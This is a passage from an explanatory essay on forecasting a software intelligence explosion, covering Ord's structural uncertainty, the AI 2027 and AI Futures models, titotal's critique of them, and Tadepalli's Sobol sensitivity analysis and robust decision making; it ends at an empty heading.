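After six months, the first two equations differ by about 3 per cent, far less than the error in any measurement of software quality. After 15 months they differ ninefold, and soon after that the difference becomes infinite. As with O'Hagan's heated object, the early data contain little information about what comes later. Ord shows that whether A reaches infinity depends on how growth responds to A at every level, so a shortfall at one level can be made up at another. Measurements over a limited range therefore cannot establish whether A reaches infinity without an assumption about the form of the equation.

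This is the most damaging kind of structural uncertainty, but it matters more for some purposes than for others. Nobody expects infinite software quality, and governments would struggle with much less. Ord notes that if AI made research only ten times as fast and progress then stayed at that speed, there would be a decade of AI progress every year. He thinks progress will most likely accelerate while the generation time falls, then grow exponentially at a fast rate once it can fall no further, and finally level off. For someone preparing for that, the delay in the table's last column matters more than the infinity in its second, because a three-month delay cuts the improvement after a year from 26-fold to about fivefold.

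The choice of measure adds to the difficulty. If one measure of ability grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, and neither is obviously the right measure of intelligence. Some measures can reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. For example, the average time before a system makes a mistake becomes infinite when its reliability reaches 100 per cent. Ord believes that the time horizons published by the research organisation METR, which track the length of tasks that AI can complete, behave similarly.

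### What people could observe early

Li and colleagues ask how soon an ideal observer could tell an explosion from steady exponential growth. In their model, progress arrives as separate ideas at random times. Each idea improves the software by the same percentage, and in an explosion each one also makes the next arrive sooner. The observer sees every idea, knows the initial rate of arrival and knows how strong the acceleration would be. The task is to decide which process is under way with at most a 5 per cent chance of error in either case. When the ideas are small, the number of them that the observer needs is about

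n ≈ 3.19 / ℓ^(2/3)

where ℓ is the increase in the logarithm of the arrival rate with each idea.

Suppose each idea improves the software by 1 per cent. With λ − β at 0.39, ℓ is 0.39 × log(1.01), or about 0.0039, and the formula gives 129 ideas, against an exact answer of 130. At the start about 15.5 ideas arrive each month, so 130 would take 8.4 months if growth were steady. In an explosion they take 6.6 months on average, and A reaches infinity about 10 months later. Larger steps shorten the warning. When each idea doubles the software's quality, the observer needs nine ideas, which take 17.3 months, and has less than two months left on average.

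Ten months would be useful, but real observers would do worse. Li and colleagues suggest, without proof, that observers who did not know the initial rate would need about 1.6 times as many ideas. Ideas are also hard to count reliably. Li and colleagues mention the 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026. OpenAI withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error, and nobody knows how many of the rest amount to a separate advance. The test also compares only two possibilities. By the time 130 ideas have arrived, the software is 3.6 times as good as at the start, but the standard and logarithmic equations still nearly coincide, so the observer would know that progress was accelerating but not which equation it was following.

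Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have learned most of what they can from existing records and should run experiments. They propose giving different researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much each improves the software, which would show directly how far computing limits research. They would also test whether algorithms that work in small training runs work in large ones, and measure how much past progress came from better data, since an explosion may be less likely if most progress came from data. These experiments resemble the inexpensive tests at the bottom of an engineer's pyramid, but checking the largest scale requires enough computing for a leading company's main training run, which few organisations have. Ho and Whitfill do not expect the experiments to settle the question, and results from human researchers or today's AI might not apply to AI that works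 alone.

Companies could also publish more about their own research. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 measures, including how researchers spend their time, how many researchers a company employs, how it divides its computing between uses, and what share of its research budget goes on equipment rather than people. They want these measures because benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, mainly cover programming and may not show how much AI speeds up real work. They recommend using the measures together because each has weaknesses that others can make up for.

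According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. Li and colleagues cite a report by OpenAI that by mid-August its coding agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day worked by a human employee. These large changes make it more likely that research effort will come to depend mainly on AI, but the figures are not estimates of r. If r is 0.8, a company could go from 26 to 100 per cent automation and its progress could then slow down. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some observers see this use of AI in research as the start of a feedback loop, while others compare it to the move from paper to spreadsheets.

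The less striking measures on the list would be more useful for estimating r. If several companies reported how fast their staff, experimental computing and software efficiency were growing, outsiders could use measurements instead of guesses to redo the calculation that gave 0.96, and could repeat it as AI took over more of the work. If r stayed the same while the automated share of research rose from a quarter to three-quarters, that would be the best evidence so far that the equation applies to machines as well as people.

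## AI takeoff forecast from a benchmark trend: AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

The economists' equation describes what happens once AI does all the research, but not when that will be. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, estimates the date by extending a trend in test results. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later. The story came with a timelines model. That model and its successor both rely on measurements by METR.

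### METR's time horizon

METR gives a set of tasks, mostly in programming and AI research, to people and to AI models. It records how long each task takes a person, then fits an S-shaped curve that relates an AI model's chance of success to that time. The *50 per cent time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent, measured by how long people need and not by how long the AI works. The *80 per cent time horizon* is usually about a quarter as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of about an hour and an 80 per cent horizon of about 15 minutes. If the curve has the usual logistic form, that model would succeed on about a fifth of four-hour tasks.

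By early 2025, METR had data on 11 AI models. Their time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every three and a half months in 2024–2025. METR extended the trend as a simple exponential because it thought there were too few data points to justify a more complicated curve. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026), which used a revised set of tasks, reported a doubling time of 89 days since 2024.

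The tasks are better specified than most real work, and the people who set the human times were often unfamiliar with them. Experts familiar with the tasks would be faster, which would shorten the AI's horizons. The fitting method can also give a lower horizon to an AI model that improves on some of the tasks.

A more serious problem for forecasters is that the best AI models have reached the limit of what METR's current tasks can reliably measure. METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Longer tasks cost far more to build and to test on people. The forecasts depend on horizons of months or years, which nobody can currently measure.

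### The model behind AI 2027

The timelines model estimates when AI companies will have a *superhuman coder*. This is an AI as productive as a leading company's coding staff would be with 30 times as many coders, each as good as the company's best coder and 30 times as fast.

In the simpler of its two versions, the 80 per cent horizon starts at 15 minutes and grows until it reaches a threshold that each forecaster chose by judgement. Eli Lifland chose ten years of human work, and Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half. The program then adds some months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough. It runs many times with different parameter values. The doubling time stays constant in about 40 per cent of runs, and in about another 40 per cent each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. A separate part of the program moves all the dates earlier to allow for AI speeding up AI research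 in the meantime.

AI 2027 favors the second version, which starts from the date when AI matches the best human on RE-Bench, another METR test. It then extends the horizon trend to a lower threshold and adds guesses for how long AI would take to close five or six remaining gaps between test tasks and real work. These guesses add up to about two years.

### An infinity that hardly depends on the data

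In June 2025 a pseudonymous computational physicist, titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked through the code. Let T be the length of the first doubling and α the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the one before. The first n doublings then take

t = T · (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α

The median values were T = 4.5 months and α = 0.1. As n grows, t approaches T/α, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. For later dates, the formula gives complex numbers, which are meaningless as time horizons.

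The starting horizon does not appear in T/α. The table shows how long each curve takes to reach each threshold, before accounting for AI speeding up research. A month is 167 working hours, and a year is 2,000.

| Starting horizon | Threshold | Doublings needed | Each doubling 10% shorter (months) | Constant doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 10 | 29 | 45 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 16 | 37 | 73 |
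| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 46 | 44.6 | 206 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 52 | 44.8 | 234 |

A Reddit user tested this by running the model's code with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, but the median moved to 2035, from published medians of 2027 to 2028. It moved because most runs did not use shrinking doubling times, and those runs depend strongly on the starting point. The model as a whole therefore responded to its data, but the runs with shrinking doubling times, which supplied most of the early dates, barely did.

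titotal accepts that such a curve could still be a fair approximation for a few years, since the program stops using it at the threshold. But the authors would then need evidence for this curve in particular. They pointed to the recent speed-up, which METR had warned might be a one-time gain from a new kind of training. They also argued that companies were releasing new AI models sooner after training them. That would make the recent trend look steeper than it really was, so it counts against their conclusion, and they agreed to drop it.

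Their best argument was that going from week-long to year-long tasks might be about half as hard as going from hour-long to week-long ones. Each step is about six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is roughly 0.5, so the 10 per cent figure fits, but the estimate of half is still a guess. People who can manage a week's project may need few new skills for a year's project, but AI learns from examples, and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects.

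The program also set α at 10 per cent, with no uncertainty. With Lifland's threshold, this gives a wait of 37 months, but the wait would be 51 months if α were 5 per cent and 28 months if it were 15 per cent.

To show how little the data constrain the shape, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's points, each with three parameters. They fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. A further comparison used six curves, each with a story that might justify it:

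| Curve | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's curve, with Jurkovic's values | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Slowly accelerating curve | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

The first curve now looks wrong because mid-2026 has passed without a superhuman coder. The levelling-off curve would be right only if the 80 per cent horizon stopped growing at ten hours, a limit titotal chose arbitrarily.

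### Errors in code, in numbers and in equations

Some of the other complaints concern *verification*, because the program did not do what the write-up described. The authors fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores to estimate when AI would match the best human, and got a date between early 2026 and early 2027. The simulation did not use that result. It used ranges entered by Lifland (September 2025 to January 2031) and Jurkovic (August 2025 to November 2026). The authors also circulated a graph as a picture of their forecast, but the model had not produced it. Its caption described each doubling as 15 per cent easier, whereas the code used 10 per cent.

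Other complaints concern calibration. The program fixed the starting horizon at exactly 15 minutes, although METR's estimate had a wide margin of error. It also took the doubling time from the latest data, which could reflect a temporary burst of progress. Once the program added the research speed-up, its median curves matched METR's past measurements poorly.

The allowance for research speed-ups had a *structural* problem. When titotal ran it backwards, it made AI progress in 2025 about 66 per cent faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of the gain from AI tools was 3 to 30 per cent. The formula made AI's contribution grow exponentially from the present but applied the same exponential to all research on algorithms, so human researchers' contribution also shrank towards nothing going back in time. A formula that modelled the two contributions separately would not have this problem.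 The assumption that each doubling takes less time than the last and the omission of causes such as the supply of training data are also structural choices.

Mistakes in the code are the easiest to fix, because anyone can read 300 lines and compare them with the text. A better calibration needs more measurements. But even perfect measurements of horizons up to 15 minutes could not have narrowed the six curves to one, so fixing the code and the calibration would not have resolved the structural criticisms.

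### Lifland's reply

Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, accepted several of the errors, including the misleading graph, and paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding them. But he did not think they overturned the conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. His revised model used a range of values for α. Its median dates for the arrival of a superhuman coder were 2029 and 2030, with a roughly 25 to 40 per cent chance of arrival by the end of 2027.

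He agreed that more empirical validation would be welcome, but said it was not yet feasible for a model that includes all the important factors. He also defended adjusting the numbers by intuition. He thought theirs was the least bad model available, and that publishing it let readers see where the estimates came from and gave others something to criticise and improve.

Part of this is right, because leaving a factor out is also an assumption. A forecaster who just extends METR's line assumes that AI will never speed up AI research more than the trend already reflects. But the least bad model may still be inadequate for its purpose. The model was hardly needed to show that nobody could rule out 2027, since the third curve in the table reaches Jurkovic's threshold that year even if doubling times don't shrink. Estimating a median date required a justification for the curve's shape, and there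 wasn't one. Lifland conceded that he had probably tuned the parameters to his existing beliefs to some extent, though unintentionally, and that having so many free parameters is a reason to distrust the forecasts.

### The AI Futures Model of December 2025

The group replaced this model with a new one, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which covers both the date of full coding automation and the takeoff after it. It has three stages:

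1. AI automates coding. The stage ends with an *automated coder*, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff.
2. AI acquires *research taste*, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends with a *superhuman AI researcher*, which makes human researchers obsolete.
3. AI improves itself without human help, until it reaches superintelligence or progress fizzles out for lack of computing power.

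The equations are the same throughout, but different parameters matter at each stage, and the evidence for them gets thinner.

| Input | Source of the value |
|---|---|
| Present time horizon and its recent growth | METR's measurements |
| Growth of computing and research staff | Past figures, with a slowdown that the authors project |
| Time horizon of an automated coder | Judgement |
| How much easier each doubling of the horizon becomes | Judgement, informed by the trend |
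| Speed at which AI's research taste improves | Inferred from how fast AI passed through the human range on other skills |

If only research taste improves in the third stage, each doubling of research speed takes 20 per cent longer than the one before under Lifland's median parameter values. But the parameters are so uncertain that the doublings get quicker in 38 per cent of simulations. In 17 per cent of all simulations, they shorten at least as fast as in the old model, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the last. The full model also includes progress from more computing power and better coding, so its takeoff is faster than these figures suggest.

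Lifland and Kokotajlo both set their forecasts later than the model's output. Lifland moved his median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes and thought a shortage of training data might slow progress. Kokotajlo moved his median from 2029 to 2030. He trusted the model less on how fast takeoff would go than on when it would start, because hardly anyone had studied the takeoff itself.

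These adjustments play the same role as Kennedy and O'Hagan's model discrepancy, a term representing the gap between a model and reality, but the forecasters set them by intuition, and no observations constrain them. Still, Lifland had similarly adjusted the earlier model's forecast from December 2028 to 2030, and by the end of 2025 he thought his date looked better than the model's.

### A median that moved without much new data

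The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one. The AI Futures Project reported that changes to the model had affected the authors' views more than new evidence had. Lifland's breakdown of the five-year difference, for the superhuman coder, makes this clear:

| Change | Delay (years) |
|---|---|
| Horizons grew more slowly than expected | 0.6 |
| Other new parameter estimates | about 0.4 |
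| AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated | about 2 |
| Slower projected growth in computing and staff | about 1 |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | about 1 |

Only the first row is clearly a new measurement of AI, and it accounts for about an eighth of the total. The largest row comes from the part of the old model that failed when titotal ran it backwards. The authors found that this part had ignored diminishing returns to research, and that a bug had exaggerated how much AI would help researchers in the years before the superhuman coder.

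The April 2025 forecast gave a wide range of dates, but that range came from varying the numbers in a single set of equations. Under the new model, the chance that a superhuman coder arrives before the old model's median date is only 9 per cent, compared with 50 per cent under the old one. Anyone who had taken the original range as the full uncertainty would have been badly overconfident.

The revision still had a basis in theory. Diminishing returns are among the better-supported ideas in the economics of research, and a model that includes them is better than one that ignores them, whatever the latest AI can do. In this modest case, theory corrected a forecast without new observations. But theory didn't determine how large the correction should be, and nobody has a reason to think the next overlooked factor will matter less than this one did.

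### How the interim predictions turned out

*AI 2027* made many predictions for 2025, and its forecasters graded them in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each measurable quantity, they divided the actual pace of progress by the predicted pace. They concluded that progress was running at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace.

| Quantity | Prediction | Outcome |
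|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue by the end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| First $500 billion valuation of an AI company | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Growth of the 80% time horizon | – | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |

The horizon has two grades because there were two predictions to compare it with. Progress kept up with a typical model run that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, but fell well short of the curve in the misleading graph. Forecasters need to say beforehand which curve is the forecast, because it is easy to choose the more flattering comparison in hindsight.

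The worst grades were for predictions of how much AI would speed up AI research. The AI Futures Project explains that its starting estimate was too high, so it had misjudged the speedup at the time of the forecast as well as the future speedup. METR later ran a trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. The project's new estimate for late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for the start of that year.

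In August 2026 the group raised the overall figure to between 70 and 90 per cent. Some of that rise may reflect faster progress, but the group had also removed older predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025. The SWE-bench score had risen by only 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, so dropping that prediction would by itself raise the average.

### The forecasts of 2026

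By April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and Lifland had moved his by a similar amount. Kokotajlo moved his partly because he now thought an automated coder would need a time horizon of one year rather than three. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months if horizons double every four months. A forecaster can therefore move the date substantially by reinterpreting the benchmark, without any new benchmark results.

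Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, tried to depend less on this threshold. They added two other ways to date the automated coder, one based on revenue and the other on *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. In a simplified version of the uplift method, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponded to an uplift of 20. The wait is then

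5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months

which ends in the spring of 2028. Present uplift is hard to measure, though. Anthropic's staff put it at about 4 in an internal survey, and Kokotajlo took 1.04, from a METR study that probably underestimated the effect, as something like a lower bound. Those values would give waits of 13 and 44 months.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. As with climate models, agreement is weaker evidence if the errors are related. The same people chose the parameters for all three methods, and all three feed into the same larger model. Lifland and colleagues say they tried not to look at the results while choosing the parameters, but may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland did see the output of the simple uplift model before setting his values. The team also made the model simulate the training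 run needed before better software produces a better AI. This made very fast takeoffs less likely, as the three-month delay did in the economists' equation.

The largest change came in November 2026. After 11 weeks at Anthropic, four METR researchers estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as in earlier years, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. These forecasters now all expect a superhuman AI researcher during 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, had given it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

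This time an observation moved the forecast, but outsiders can't fully check it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as commercially sensitive. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it hard to say by how much. The unreleased AI models matter to the result because someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with no lasting change of pace, as the blogger thezvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A later post by thezvi, *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent.

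### What interim success can show about takeoff

In about 19 months, the forecasts moved from 2027 to the early 2030s and most of the way back. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, that won't show that the April 2025 model was right, because the model exaggerated how much AI was already helping and ignored diminishing returns. The date would be accurate partly by luck, as with some climate projections from the 1970s in which one omission partly cancelled another.

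Revenue, computing power and time horizons that keep pace with *AI 2027* are hard to reconcile with the view that AI was about to stall in 2025. They help less in choosing between forecasters who expected the same test scores but drew different conclusions from them. For example, Epoch AI's *How Well Did Forecasters Predict 2025 AI Progress* reports that Lifland and the company Mechanize have different timelines largely because they disagree about how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards human-level AI.

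The results also come almost entirely from the first stage. Suppose two forecasters agree on everything up to the superhuman AI researcher, after which research speed takes six months to double for the first time. One thinks each later doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the last, and the other thinks it takes 1.2 times as long. Ten doublings take 19 months on the first view and 13 years on the second. Both forecasters would have made the same 2025 predictions on everything the group graded, so scores on those predictions can't show which of them is right about the later doublings.

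For the same reason, it is risky to assume that the rest of the scenario will unfold at its pace so far. The authors did this when they used the 65 per cent figure to place the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. Their estimate assumes that whatever slowed the first stage will slow the later ones in the same proportion. They then allowed for slower growth in computing and staff, which moved the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, but they had to take that correction from the model they were trying to check.

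Measurements that bear directly on the later stages would be more useful. METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic is one example, because it concerns the feedback loop, although people still direct the work. Halstead cites another, a preliminary result from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. Giving such a test to successive AI models would let forecasters estimate how quickly research taste improves before AI does all the research. They would still have to assume that it keeps improving in the same way once it can no longer be compared with that of humans.

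## Sensitivity analysis and decisions under deep uncertainty, worked on a takeoff model

Researchers can't check a takeoff model's forecast against a real takeoff because none has been observed. Anyone with the model can still use sensitivity analysis to find out which assumptions the forecast depends on. Researchers can use the results to decide what to measure next, and a government can use them to see whether a disagreement about the forecast affects what it should do.

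Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, complain that modellers often confuse uncertainty analysis with sensitivity analysis. An uncertainty analysis measures how widely the output varies when the inputs vary, and a sensitivity analysis measures how much of that variation is due to each input.

### Changing one input at a time

Many modellers set every input to its best estimate, change one input to its lowest and highest values, put it back, and go on to the next. The results are easy to interpret, because any change in the output must come from the one input that changed. But the modeller never sees what happens when several best estimates are wrong at once. With ten inputs the method takes 21 runs, and none of them is among the 1,024 combinations in which every input is at one of its extremes.

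Andrea Saltelli and Paola Annoni's *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010) gives a geometric argument against varying one input at a time. The possible combinations of inputs can be pictured as a cube with the best estimates at its centre. A modeller who moves only one input at a time never leaves the largest ball that fits inside the cube. The ball fills 52 per cent of the cube with three inputs, but only 0.25 per cent with ten.

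The argument is slightly unfair, since no practical number of runs could fill a ten-dimensional cube either. The unexplored corners also matter only when inputs *interact*, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another, so their effects don't simply add up.

Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 2012 to 2017 and found that about a third varied only one input at a time in their sensitivity analysis. This method is safe for linear models, but only 7 per cent of the models were clearly linear. They suggest that some modellers avoid fuller methods because these would reveal an inconveniently wide range of outputs.

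### Sobol indices

Sobol indices, which carry the name of the mathematician Ilya Sobol, take interactions into account. The analyst draws all the inputs at random, many times, and calculates the variance of the output Y. The *first-order index* of an input X₁ is

S₁ = Var(E[Y | X₁]) / Var(Y)

where E[Y | X₁] is the average output when X₁ has a given value and the other inputs still vary. It is the share of the variance that we should expect to get rid of by learning X₁ alone. The *total index* is

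T₁ = 1 − Var(E[Y | all inputs except X₁]) / Var(Y)

which is the share we should expect to be left with after learning everything except X₁. If the inputs are independent, the total index is at least as large as the first-order index, and the difference is due to interactions.

Suppose Y = X₁·X₂, where the two inputs are independent and each averages zero. For example, each might be −1 or 1 with equal probability. If we learn that X₁ is 1, Y is still equally likely to be −1 or 1. In general, E[Y | X₁] = X₁·E[X₂] = 0, so S₁ is 0, and S₂ is 0 for the same reason. Since X₂ alone explains none of the variance in Y, T₁ = 1 − S₂ = 1, and likewise T₂ = 1.

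All the variance in this example comes from the interaction. A modeller who moved one input at a time from the centre would get Y = 0 every time and conclude that neither input matters. Someone who looked only at the first-order indices would make the same mistake. A modeller can safely ignore an input only if its total index is close to zero.

### Two conditions for a software intelligence explosion

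*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies both kinds of analysis to a takeoff model. Tadepalli starts from the economists' equation for research but objects to how it measures research effort. In the standard model, enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

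Tadepalli divides AI progress into two parts. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing. Research needs every kind of task, and extra work on one is a poor replacement for work on another. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster but people hold up the rest. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks. With computing and the number of human researchers fixed, growth explodes only if both of these ratios are above 1:

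- efficiency ratio = e / n
- capability ratio = k·s·h / ((1 − σ)·n)

Here e is the growth rate of efficiency and n is the growth rate of research input, which Tadepalli measures mainly by the staff of AI companies. The efficiency ratio is the returns to research, r, calculated for the cost of running AI instead of training it.

The capability ratio is harder to estimate, because nobody has published a list of which research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead. The horizon grows at rate h, and s is the share of that growth due to better software rather than more training computation. He assumes that the share of research work in tasks longer than T hours is proportional to T^(−k). With k at 1.31, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that people still do.

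The last input, σ, measures how well work on one task can replace work on another. Halving the share of tasks that only people can do doubles the maximum research possible with unlimited computing if σ is 0, and raises it almost sixfold if σ is 0.61.

The table gives the baseline and range of each input. The last two columns show how the ratios change when only that input varies across its range. With every input at its baseline, the efficiency ratio is 1.07 and the capability ratio is about 3.5.

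| Input | Baseline | Range | Efficiency ratio | Capability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth (e) | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 | 0.49 to 2.35 | no change |
| Research-input growth (n) | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 | 1.44 to 0.80 | 4.7 to 2.6 |
| Time-horizon growth (h) | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 | no change | 2.8 to 4.2 |
| Software's share of that growth (s) | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | no change | 2.3 to 5.4 |
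| Spread of task lengths (k) | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | no change | 1.4 to 5.0 |
| Substitution between tasks (σ) | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | no change | 1.4 to 8.0 |

The capability ratio stays above 1 in every row, but it falls to 0.54 if k is 0.52 and σ is 0 at the same time. A lack of capability could therefore prevent an explosion, even though the rows alone suggest it never could.

### The 200,000 draws

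Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs from distributions based on these ranges. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws, only the capability condition in 37 per cent, only the efficiency condition in 7 per cent, and neither in 7 per cent. The capability condition therefore failed in about one draw in seven, although nothing in the one-at-a-time table indicates that it could fail.

He then calculated Sobol indices for an output that is 1 if growth explodes and 0 if it doesn't.

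| Input | First-order index |
|---|---|
| Efficiency growth | 0.45 |
| Research-input growth | 0.11 |
| Spread of task lengths | 0.02 |
| Substitution between tasks | 0.02 |
| Software's share of horizon growth | 0.01 |
| Time-horizon growth | 0.00 |
| *All inputs except efficiency growth, jointly* | *0.24* |

According to the last row, learning the other five inputs together would remove 24 per cent of the variance. The total index for efficiency growth is the share that would remain, 0.76. It exceeds the first-order index of 0.45 because efficiency growth interacts with the other inputs. For instance, fast efficiency growth leads to an explosion only if the capability condition also holds. Growth never explodes in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, and it explodes in 85 per cent of draws in the fastest fifth.

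Tadepalli concludes that better measurements of efficiency progress would do more than anything else to settle whether an explosion is plausible. The capability inputs could still matter through interactions, despite their near-zero indices in the table. For example, if new data established that efficiency grows faster than 1.15, the highest value in the range for research-input growth, the efficiency condition would certainly hold and all the remaining uncertainty would be about capability.

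### Why 49 per cent is not a probability

The 49 per cent is the share of draws that end in an explosion, taken from distributions Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence. He says it is not the probability of an explosion, and he thinks the data are too noisy and too much about the past to support a precise probability.

His treatment of efficiency growth shows how much such choices matter. He combined four estimates and gave half the weight to the one closest to what the model needs. The last column of the table shows how often the efficiency ratio would exceed 1 if we used each estimate alone, with its own margin of error.

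| Evidence for efficiency growth | Estimate | Weight | Efficiency ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running AI at a fixed test score | 1.17 | 1/2 | 74% |
| Computing needed to train language models | 0.99 | 1/6 | 66% |
| Computing needed for image recognition | 0.92 | 1/6 | 55% |
| Only those improvements that help at any scale | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0% |

He sets the spread of his combined distribution by averaging the four margins of error, which ignores the disagreement between the estimates. The lowest estimate lies far below the combined range of 0.42 to 2.02. Ignoring the disagreement makes little difference to the result here. If we instead picked one of the four estimates at random for each draw, according to the weights, the efficiency ratio would exceed 1 in about 57 per cent of draws, compared with the 56 per cent he reports. Changing the weights could make a large difference,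 though, and no statistical method can determine how relevant each estimate is.

An analyst with a preferred answer could exploit this freedom. Saltelli and colleagues repeat a warning that modellers may "massage" their input ranges until the output looks acceptable, and they recommend checking for this whenever a model informs policy. Publishing the ranges and the code, as Tadepalli does, lets others check.

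Tadepalli holds some other assumptions fixed. He estimated k from only 15 tasks that take people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. He varies k, but always assumes that the same formula describes tasks lasting months. He also assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer.

The model omits the computing that experiments require, although the need for it could make an explosion harder. The upper end of the range for research-input growth comes from an estimate that counts this computing, but that treats a question about the structure of research as uncertainty about a number. On the other hand, the model counts superhuman research taste only as greater efficiency, so it excludes an explosion driven by taste. It also keeps the standard form of growth equation, though Ord has shown that other forms fit the same early data. These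 omissions push the estimate in different directions, so we can't tell whether 49 per cent is too high or too low.

### Robust decision making

Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation proposed *exploratory modelling* for problems of this kind in 1993. Analysts run many computer experiments to see what would follow from different assumptions, rather than trying to build one accurate model. They can vary the equations as well as the numbers, so one version of a takeoff model could include experimental computing and another could leave it out.

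Bankes, Robert Lempert and Steven Popper developed this into *robust decision making* in their 2003 book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes the aim as using computation to make better decisions, not better predictions. Analysts first agree with the decision-makers on what would count as failure, which policies are available and what is uncertain. They then simulate each policy in many futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, use these to improve the policy, and test it again. In one of Lempert's examples, the planning body SACOG asks under what conditions it would meet its goals for mobility, equity and climate by 2035, which doesn't require a forecast of 2035.

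Tadepalli did not test any policies this way, but we can use his results to try the method. Suppose a government makes a plan assuming no software intelligence explosion. The plan fails in the 49 per cent of draws in which growth explodes. The government needs a simple description of those draws.

Benjamin Bryant and Lempert proposed a method for this in 2010, called *scenario discovery*. A computer searches for a small set of conditions, such as one input being above some value, that picks out most of the failures. *Density* is the policy's failure rate among futures that meet the conditions. *Coverage* is the share of all failures that meet them. Lempert gives an example in his slides with 75 per cent density and 82 per cent coverage, and adds that the scenario should be simple enough for people to understand.

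For the takeoff model, we can calculate both measures approximately for scenarios that depend only on efficiency growth:

| Efficiency growth above | Improvement per year | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 2.4-fold | 75% | 88% |
| 1.15 | 3.2-fold | 85% | 50% |
| 1.29 (the fastest fifth of draws) | 3.6-fold | 85% | 35% |

Raising the threshold above 1.15 gains nothing, because the efficiency condition already holds in every draw above that value and only the capability condition can fail. With a threshold of 0.86, the government misses few explosions and has a single quantity to watch. The percentages still depend on how Tadepalli distributed his draws, but the government can use the analysis to see where its plan is vulnerable without agreeing that the chance of an explosion is 49 per cent.

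### A regret table

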